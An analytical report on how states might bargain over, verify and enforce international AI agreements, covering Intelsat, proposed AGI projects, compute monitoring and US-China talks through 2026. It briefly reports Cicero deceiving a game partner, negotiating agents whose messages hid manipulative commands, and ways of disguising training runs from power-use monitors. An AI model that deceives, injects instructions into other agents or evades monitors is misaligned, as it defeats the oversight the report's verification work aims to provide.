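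A country that is confident of its lead may prefer to delay an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives an example from arms control. In a June 1955 memo, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production forever, and that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew the arms race was expensive, but he expected Moscow to give in first. The Soviet economy did eventually fall behind, but it took about thirty years, and in that time the two countries built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. An American government that was equally confident about AI would see little point in an agreement that insured it against a Chinese victory.

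The winner would also have to keep its promise after winning, which raises the commitment problem again. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding agreement is possible in principle. An early transfer of chips or shares would protect the loser better than a promise would.

### Why permanent terms take longer to settle

The terms of an AI bargain might last for centuries, which could make them harder to agree on. In Fearon's model, two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each has a different favourite. Each holds out for the deal it prefers, which leaves both worse off until one gives in. The temptation to cheat arises only after they agree.

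Political scientists had mostly argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because the threat of later retaliation deters cheating. Fearon accepts this, but adds that such states also bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. In his model, a standoff lasts on average

$$T = \frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}$$

Here x − y is how much better each state does under its favourite deal than under the other, c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. In his example, the whole yearly benefit of cooperation is in dispute (x − y = 1), and each state loses five times that amount every year without a deal. The standoff then lasts one year on average if they discount the future at 10% a year, and five years if they discount it at 2%.

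Growth can have the same effect as patience. If the benefits and costs in this example grew by 8% a year, states that discounted the future at 10% would behave like states that discounted it at 2%, and hold out for five years instead of one. However, AI could raise the cost of having no agreement, and doubling that cost would halve the delay.

The formula describes the slowest outcome the model allows, and Fearon stresses that states often settle faster, especially if they can split the difference. His evidence is also suggestive rather than systematic. One example is the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, in which negotiators made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, American and European negotiators let several deadlines pass while each side waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. If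 both sides knew when the chance for an AI deal would end, that date could work like the 1967 deadline, but they probably won't know it.

Fearon also finds that states don't bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody can enforce, though they may still sign something vague for political reasons. So if the United States and China readily promised to share the benefits of superintelligence, it might mean that neither expected the promise to hold.

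His model suggests two ways to shorten the bargaining. The first is to write terms that don't name anyone. If a treaty gives 60% to whoever wins and 40% to whoever loses, rather than 60% to the United States and 40% to China, two evenly matched states have nothing to fight over, because neither knows which share it will get. The second is to make the agreement temporary, because a better deal is worth less if it will soon expire. The founders of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, chose a temporary agreement.

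### How Intelsat began with a temporary deal

The United States was clearly ahead in communications satellites. In a position paper from February 1964, printed in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, American officials noted that no other country had launched any. They thought their bargaining power might be greatest in the first years, while the United States had a monopoly on the technology. They also expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), an American company that Congress had created in 1962, run the system at first.

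The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government wanted a Cold War victory in developing countries, and imposing an American system on them would have spoiled that. Officials also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly, and the satellites were useless abroad without ground stations in other countries. The government committed to an international system before consulting its partners.

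The temporary agreement on a global commercial communications satellite system opened for signature and took effect on 20 August 1964, about six months after the two sides first met officially in Rome, even though at least eleven countries had an interest in every clause. The text, published in the UK government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could have no more than 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6%.

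On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States still needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes, which at first meant winning over some Europeans. If certain decisions were still deadlocked after sixty days, 8.5% was enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

In return for these favourable terms, the United States agreed to negotiate permanent ones, which the members hoped to bring into force by January 1970. Talks opened in February 1969, but the members did not agree on a text until May 1971, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

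The timing fits Fearon's argument, since the temporary terms took months and the permanent ones took years. But this is only one case, and many more countries took part in the later talks. More surprisingly, the United States gave up its majority. The 1964 agreement stayed in force until its members replaced it, so the United States could have kept control by stalling. But France and West Germany had decided in 1967 to build their own satellites, and the system still depended on foreign customers and ground stations. The United States kept its promise while its partners had ways to penalize it for breaking it, whereas a country with superintelligence might not need partners at all.

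### An Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill uses Intelsat as the model for a joint AI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, giving it a monopoly, at least for a while. MacAskill hopes this would give the project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

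The United States would have 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% and countries that follow the rules 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would depend on shares, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

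The founders' rule would probably protect the other members more than the two-thirds majority would. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, those shares would carry no votes, and the American 52% would become 67.5% of the votes (52 out of 77). The United States would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, unless the treaty fixed its vote at 52%. Under the founders' rule, it would always need the support of at least five of the other eight founders.

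To make the rules harder to break, half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the centres down with a kill switch. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, which nobody could unlock without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Unlike a promise to share, these measures would take effect before anyone had AGI. But they would have to work against a government with soldiers and engineers inside half of the data centres, and nobody has tested anything like that.

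Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits, permission to trade in AI products, and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

As with Intelsat, the terms would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), defends the delay by arguing that people will design better institutions after more thought and with AI's help. This is reasonable, and a temporary deal should also be quicker to reach. But it could put the most important negotiation after the race, when the uncertainty that made sharing attractive has gone. If the temporary terms stayed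 in force until members replaced them, as Intelsat's did, the United States would have good reason to stall. The treaty could instead reduce the American share automatically if the talks failed, but the United States would then be less willing to sign it.

### Would governments near AGI behave differently?

Such a project looks very unlikely today, but MacAskill thinks governments might behave differently if they knew AGI was close, because any country that fell behind could lose all its power. The Netherlands, for example, might threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or several countries might start a joint AI project, much as European countries jointly created the aircraft maker Airbus.

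If American leaders see AI as about as important as electricity or the internet, MacAskill thinks they would mainly value a joint project for sharing costs. If they think an intelligence explosion is a real possibility, with the economy perhaps doubling in a year, they would pay far more to secure chips and talent, and other countries' threats would be more believable. He thinks a joint project is more likely in the second situation, but that the first situation is more likely to occur.

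He is probably right that governments would do things that now seem absurd. The Baruch Plan would have been hard to imagine two years before the United States proposed it, but the Soviet Union turned it down. Fear makes unusual offers more likely without making rivals accept them, and a country that feared losing everything might prefer sabotage to a minority share. Because such offers become more likely, it makes sense to have a draft ready, as the negotiators of 1963 and 1986 did, without expecting that anyone will sign it.

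### Owning shares in each other's companies

States could also insure themselves without a joint project, by investing in each other's AI companies. One proposal would keep AI development in ordinary companies and encourage governments, pension funds and individuals everywhere to buy shares, perhaps limiting any one foreign country's stake to 20%. Each company's home government would still set safety rules but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

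Suppose the American AI industry ends up worth 90 and the Chinese one 10, or the other way round. If each country owns 30% of the other's industry, the winner gets 66 and the loser 34. Neither country has to admit that it might lose, and investors can start buying stakes without waiting for a treaty. Rich and powerful people in both countries would also lose money if governments stopped respecting foreign ownership, so they would have a reason to defend the arrangement.

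Shares would reach more people than a purely American project, which would leave out about 96% of the world's population. But the shares would be spread very unequally, since the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Governments could buy shares for their citizens, although poor countries could not afford many.

Foreign shareholders are also most likely to lose their holdings during a conflict, when they most need protection. During the First World War, the US government seized the American business of the German drug company Bayer and auctioned it in 1918. Even in peacetime, shares would entitle a country to dividends but not to the use of the most capable AI. A rival's government could forbid a country to buy a company's products even if that country owned a fifth of the company. China would therefore have good reason to continue its own AI programme, however many shares it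 held in American companies. Cross-ownership could reduce the economic harm of losing to a rival, but it would do little to reassure a state that feared military defeat.

### China's exclusion and America's majority

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would not accept it. He would encourage China to join later, and keeps Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. But the argument for sharing before the race is decided applies most strongly to the two countries that might win it. A project run by the United States and its allies would protect the allies from American dominance while making the race with China more one-sided.

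The United States treated the Soviet Union in much the same way in 1964. According to the State Department, its legal adviser recommended waiting to talk to Moscow until talks with the Europeans had advanced far enough that Soviet participation would pose minimal risk. In Geneva that June, Soviet officials objected to an American majority based on telephone traffic, a measure that left out television. Moscow stayed out and founded a rival satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small and did no harm, but a rival AGI project that cut corners on safety to catch up could endanger everyone.

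China could stay outside and still receive benefits, but only by giving up its frontier models while the United States and its allies built theirs. The Baruch Plan would have put the Soviet Union in a similar position. China would get a promise about its sovereignty from countries that might soon be strong enough to ignore it. Access and profits would make the offer more attractive, but the members could later withdraw them.

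The project could also concentrate power dangerously. Forethought argues that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, whoever controlled the first project could become something like a world government. It therefore prefers several governments to one, and democracies to a mixture of democracies and dictatorships. It would also fix each country's votes in advance, so that none could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. These safeguards make sense if such a project is going to exist, but a monopoly also removes the competing companies and countries that might otherwise limit one another. MacAskill lists abuse of power among the project's drawbacks compared with regulated private companies.

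The United States might reject even this arrangement. It already has most of the leading AI companies, and a government that expected to win could see little reason to let Germany or New Zealand vote on how its AI behaves. MacAskill replies that joining would secure the supply of chips, spread the cost and attract foreign researchers, and that the United States would still control most decisions. He adds that the project demands so little of the United States that other countries' threats might not need to be very credible to persuade it to join. But those light demands also mean that the project would give other countries little protection. They could get stronger guarantees only while the United States still depended on their machines, money and researchers, or still thought it might lose.

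## Could AI help states negotiate agreements and check compliance?

If AI progresses quickly, the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines to the United States may have only a year or two to win guarantees from it. Treaties often take longer. But AI could also speed up diplomacy by finding terms that both sides accept, letting them bargain without revealing secrets, checking whether they comply, and penalising violations automatically. Researchers have tested AI mediators and some ways of checking compliance, but confidential bargaining between states and automatic enforcement are still proposals.

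Saving even a modest amount of time would help. Suppose a treaty takes 24 months, with six for drafting and technical studies, six for governments to decide what they will concede, and twelve for ratification. If AI made the drafting and studies ten times faster, the treaty would take almost 19 months. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow about 36-fold over those 19 months, compared with about 100-fold over 24. The other 18 months are harder to shorten because people and institutions would still set the pace, as MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

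### Finding terms that both sides accept

A treaty usually settles many questions at once. Ten questions with five possible answers each give almost ten million packages, and diplomats can discuss only a few of them. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Qureshi suggests that AI could simulate thousands of hours of negotiation and test a vast number of packages before proposing one. It might find, for example, that one state mainly wants to keep inspectors out of its military bases while the other mainly wants quick access to civilian data centres.

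AI agreements may suit this kind of search. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists choices that states could trade against each other, including how certain they need to be of compliance, how long after an activity checks happen, and where the checking equipment is located.

The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. People in small groups each gave a written opinion on a British political question. One AI model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the most promising drafts, collected criticisms of the winner and wrote a revised version. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the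 AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were often less divided afterwards.

A 56% preference is a small advantage, and the human mediators were not professional diplomats. The participants also had little reason to misrepresent their views, because the statements did not bind anyone. The experiment is decent evidence that AI can quickly draft a compromise once people have said honestly what they want, but governments often aren't honest about what they want.

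In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues had competitors write instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant ones got better terms in the deals they reached. So AI negotiators can face the same choice as human ones between holding out and settling. Some competitors also hid commands in their agents' messages to manipulate the other side's agent. Any government that lets an AI system read a rival's proposals runs the same risk.

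AI systems that negotiate well can also deceive. In 2022 Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in 40 online games of *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players make and break alliances. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later found that it had promised to protect one player after planning with another to attack that player.

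The benefits may also go mainly to the strongest states. Qureshi warns that groups with better negotiating tools could use them to gain an advantage over others, and that the most powerful will have the best tools by default. A small country might reasonably refuse an American or Chinese AI mediator. Each side could bring its own AI adviser, but this would help the weaker side much less if its adviser were a year behind.

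AI advisers can also make serious mistakes in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had leading AI models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. Models may behave differently when advising a real president, but that isn't a good reason to let them negotiate unsupervised.

### Bargaining without revealing secrets

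In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. Each government had a reason to hide how far it would go. A neutral AI mediator could ask each side in confidence for its true limit and reveal only whether the limits overlapped.

But confidentiality alone doesn't make people honest. In a standard economic model, a buyer and a seller each have a secret price limit, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. They send sealed bids to a mediator, who sets the price halfway between the bids if the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks. Both exaggerate to get a better price, so they reach a deal only if the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does. They miss 44% of the deals that would benefit both, but those are the least valuable ones, so they still obtain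 84% of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that no other set of rules does better in this case unless an outsider adds money.

A mediator could overcome this limit if it could check what the parties told it, for instance by reading their internal documents. The think tank IFP describes a similar idea for checking compliance, in which an AI inspector would examine a state's sensitive information, give only a minimal answer such as "no violation", and then have its memory wiped. No government has let a rival's AI inspect its sensitive information in this way.

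Organisations have shown on a smaller scale that they can run calculations on each other's secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, ran it on private data from more than one of them, and saw only the result. The demonstration used a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Many of the newest AI chips support confidential computing.

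Harack thinks such technology is good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because it wasn't designed to withstand attacks by the United States or China. He also argues that code makes a better inspector than a person, because both sides can check every byte of a program, whereas a person may remember things unrelated to the treaty. This argument is strong for a short program but much weaker for an AI inspector, because nobody can yet predict from a large model's weights how it will behave in every situation. Its builder could have trained it to overlook certain violations, and the other side might never find out.

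### Why proof of compliance can expose secrets

Coe and Vaynman explain why inspections so often prevent agreement. Inspections must be good enough at catching cheating to deter both sides from trying it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or to arm more effectively. If no level of inspection does both, the states can't reach a deal.

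Suppose a state gains 20 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if caught, so a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Suppose also that inspections with more than a 60% chance of catching a violation would expose the state's defences. The two sides can then agree on any detection rate between 40% and 60%. But if a powerful new AI system raises the gain from cheating to 120, deterrence requires an 80% chance of detection, and no deal is possible. A deal becomes possible again if new equipment lets inspectors catch 80% of violations without learning about the defences.

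States sometimes resist inspections because of what else inspectors might learn. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its army and air force because they would have revealed how weak these were. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without permission.

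AI is harder to limit than battleships, and in some ways harder than air forces. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because software isn't a large object and looks much like its civilian equivalent. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this problem for technology with both civilian and military uses. Computing power has more civilian uses than nuclear fuel or even the machines that make DNA, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), and the same building might serve a hospital, a bank and an intelligence agency.

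Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections could reveal whether a state was complying and nothing else, a deal would always be possible in their model, however tempting it was to cheat. Each side would be as safe as it was without the deal, and both would save the cost of arming. This is why researchers put so much effort into checks that reveal little beyond compliance. But the model treats arms purely as an expense. AI can also earn money and help cure diseases, so a government might refuse to limit it even if the checks were perfect.

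### Measuring electricity instead of reading secrets

Most proposals for checking compliance start from the hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, gives two of the reasons: the most capable AI needs huge amounts of computing power, and activity on that scale is detectable. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that states use their declared computing power as they say and checking that they have not hidden any.

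An electricity meter can help inspectors check whether a declared data centre is training a large model or running a finished one. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. When people use a finished model, their requests arrive at all times and produce no such rhythm. An inspector could clamp a meter to the data centre's power cable and look for the rhythm without seeing any code or data.

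Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether a datacentre's power use can reveal AI training. Their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a false alarm in 1% of periods without training. The most effective of the eight disguises they tried was to vary the amount of work in each cycle enormously, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small tests, the disguise also made the operator use 93–267% more computing to get an equally good model.

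A false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day would mean about one false alarm a day across 1,000 data centres, which inspectors could probably follow up. A real training run lasts for weeks, so a cheater would have to escape notice many times, although a disguise that works one day may well work the next. The power data came from a model, not a working data centre, and other jobs with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the alarm. Still, this is progress, because as recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

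The meter also detects only training in which all the chips work in sync, and developers may change how they train. If a treaty limited AI research done by AI, much of that work would consist of running finished models, and the meter's readings would be much the same whether those models were designing a better AI or answering customers.

### Checking the work inside a data centre

Inspectors can't tell what a data centre computed from its electricity use alone. In the system Harack and colleagues propose, equipment attached to the data centre records a cryptographic commitment while it runs. This is a short string that acts as a fingerprint of the code and data without revealing them. Later, the inspected state takes the code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there check that the code and data match the fingerprint, run the agreed tests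 and report only the results. The inspecting state can also keep its tests secret, so that the other side can't prepare a model just to pass them.

Inspectors could check for violations by rerunning a small random sample of a state's computing work. If they rerun 1% of it, and a forbidden training run consists of 300 separate pieces, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one of those pieces. This method assumes that the state can't predict which pieces they will choose and that one piece is enough to recognise a violation. Baker and colleagues treat the second assumption as an open problem, because a cheater could design code and data to look innocent when inspectors see only part of them.

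If the system worked, it would remove much of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. But it would also give spies a new target, because the neutral data centre would hold, at least briefly, some of both countries' most valuable secrets, and the monitoring equipment would sit inside their AI industries. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya, reports that workshop participants stressed how easy it is to underestimate great powers' hacking skills, and that equipment for checking a treaty must not give hackers new ways in. AI makes this problem worse because its ability to find flaws in a monitoring device can help spies exploit them as well as help builders repair them.

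Even a list of chip locations can be sensitive, because a military that depends on AI won't want a rival to know where its data centres are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting sealed, monitored chips in containers that the owner can move to secret locations. This might satisfy both sides, but it needs more research.

### Finding what a state has not declared

A state can show inspectors a data centre fairly easily, but it can't easily prove that it has no others. Inspectors can narrow the problem by counting advanced AI chips. The number of these chips is finite and only a few companies can make them, so every chip that inspectors find leaves fewer for a secret project.

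*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but have identified buildings that hold only 15% of the total. The researchers concentrated on large sites and public information, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but smaller ones start to look like ordinary buildings.

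Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and supervising known ones should stay feasible as dangerous models take less computation to train, but that finding hidden chips will not. A treaty may therefore have to get most chips onto a register soon. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the computation required falls threefold a year, 10,000 chips would be enough in a little over two years. A state could then train the model in a building that satellites might miss.

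Agreements about how states train AI models are easier to check than agreements about which models they possess, because no meter or satellite can count the copies of a finished model. Missiles are easier to count because they stay in one place or move slowly, and making another takes a factory. Agreements about AI in weapons are harder still to check, because inspectors would need to see the software in drones and missiles that the state may soon have to use.

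### How long would verification take to build?

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 which agreements states could already verify, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
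| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Some parts could come much sooner. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in perhaps as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace much of the existing stock. A robust system for data centres would take a few years. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need hardly any new technology, but Baker and colleagues think their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

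If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about threefold in six months and a thousandfold in three years. A meter still works when models improve, so this growth would do less damage to metering than to a rule with a fixed technical threshold. But at this pace, devices that take months to get ready could arrive in time for many dangers, while redesigned chips could easily come too late.

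These estimates also count from when serious work begins, and it has barely begun. In August 2026 IFP described none of the main technologies as mature and said that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton counts only about 15 full-time engineers and estimates total spending so far at under £15 million. He runs a company in the field and wants the British government to invest in it, but his figures are consistent with IFP's.

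AI could speed up work on verification by writing software, designing devices and searching for weaknesses. It would do less to shorten manufacturing and installation, or the months each side's engineers spend taking apart the other's devices to look for hidden microphones and transmitters.

States that wanted an agreement sooner could rely on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. IFP agrees that a reliable deal today would probably need large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres. Using inspectors makes a quick agreement possible in principle, but states would have to accept the kind of intrusive inspections that Britain and Iraq refused.

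### Could a treaty enforce itself?

Catching a violation achieves little if nobody punishes it. Some researchers want to build the penalty into the chips. For example, each chip would need a new digital licence every month and would stop working without one. A country that broke the agreement would lose its computing power within weeks, without anyone having to threaten sanctions or war. This could ease the commitment problem by making a rising state's promises easier to believe.

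The difficulty is deciding who issues the licences. If both governments must approve each renewal, either can shut down the other's AI industry over an unrelated dispute. If both must approve a shutdown, the violator can block its own punishment, as the Soviet Union could have done with the veto it wanted to keep in 1946. Baker and colleagues are wary of tools that both check and enforce an agreement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any penalty. A panel of neutral countries could do this, but the United States and China would have to give it power over their economies.

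False alarms also do more harm when enforcement is automatic. An inspector can question a mistaken alert, but an automatic system might respond by switching off the computers that run a country's hospitals and banks. A long delay before the shutdown would allow time to correct mistakes, but it would also give a real violator time to finish its project.

The chips would be in the territory of the state they are supposed to restrain. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because the operator of a monitored data centre can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. But they set aside questions of sovereignty, and a government that held the site by force could turn the power back on. It might also remove the locks from its chips or make new chips without locks. Against a great power, shutdowns and locks would mostly buy time and make a violation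 obvious, which is still useful because the other side could respond before the violator had gained much.

More ambitiously, rivals could build an AI system together to enforce the treaty. It could watch every site at once and would have no national allegiance. But both sides would have to be sure that it would do what they intended, even after it became capable enough to overrule them. Nobody knows how to prove that about today's models, so building such a system would add a risk of losing control of AI, which the treaty was probably meant to prevent.

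### Leaders would still have to want an agreement

Good tools make an agreement possible only if governments want one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before it matters how they would enforce it, and that they do not seem to be today. At a workshop of roughly 40 people that nacicankaya describes, participants disagreed about how much finished verification technology would influence leaders. Fear that a rival would cheat is the most common excuse for racing, and verification would remove that excuse. But governments may think the benefits of racing outweigh the risks.

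Legislatures also have to consent. A senator voting on a treaty would have to trust a cryptographic proof that very few people can follow, probably on the word of experts from the government that negotiated the treaty. Chinese officials would also have to trust such a proof, and the methods behind it would have been developed largely by Americans and Europeans. According to nacicankaya, China has almost no researchers working on AI treaty verification.

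Joint experiments could help states agree on ways to check compliance. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped both governments accept the methods they later used to check limits on testing. The United States and China could do something similar with a small data centre that contained no secrets. Engineers from each country would try to hide a training run from the other's instruments, and both governments would learn how often the instruments missed one before having to rely on them.

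## Has cooperation become easier or harder as AI has advanced since 2023?

Governments have held regular summits on AI since November 2023. By December 2026 they had signed several declarations and created a United Nations panel. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, had started talks, but neither had accepted a binding limit on AI. Over the same period, AI time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, grew roughly 400-fold if they doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated.

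These three years are the best direct evidence of how governments behave while AI improves quickly. They are hard to interpret because the United States also changed presidents and fought a trade war with China.

### More signatures, weaker promises

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration and accepted that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks and meet again, but took on no legal obligations.

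The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to say what level of risk would make them stop developing a model. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk before the following summit. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

The thresholds were never set. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs and the environment. About 60 countries, including China, signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected that the statement was vague about global governance and did not cover national security well enough.

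At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. The United States, China and Britain all joined, since the commitments were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there that his country totally rejected global governance of AI.

| Date | Agreement | United States | China | Legally binding? |
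|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement | Signed | Did not sign | No |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Refused | Signed | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| September 2026 | US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | No |

Countries found the New Delhi declaration easy to sign because it required so little of them, so the rise in signatures, to about three times as many, is weak evidence that cooperation became easier. The promise about thresholds was probably the most demanding one made at any of these summits, and governments dropped it within nine months.

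The United Nations has made some progress without American support. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI every year, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. The panel's assessments could still help later negotiators if they are trusted, although the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, may ignore them.

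The main binding agreement comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. Countries that ratify it must keep their use of AI compatible with human rights and democracy. But the convention largely exempts national security, so it does little to restrain competition between the United States and China.

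### How the United States and China started talking

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. China used the meeting to object to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

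Little more happened until May 2026, when Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* links the talks to cybersecurity worries. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public so that hackers could not exploit it.

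The two governments held their first round of AI talks in September, during their eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Having such senior officials in charge makes it easier to get decisions, but both men were also negotiating over tariffs, so a quarrel about trade could easily stop the AI talks.

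### The September summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards the US and China announced that they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks are only about AI far more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint. This disagreement is harmless, but an alert about a cyberattack would need clearer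 language.

Trump also made clear that he wanted to share little. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also said the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The incident channel requires no such sharing, which helps explain why he accepted it. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that the governments had not said which incidents would trigger it or what they would tell each other. By 17 November they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1963 hotline agreement, by contrast, specified the cable route and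 equipment.

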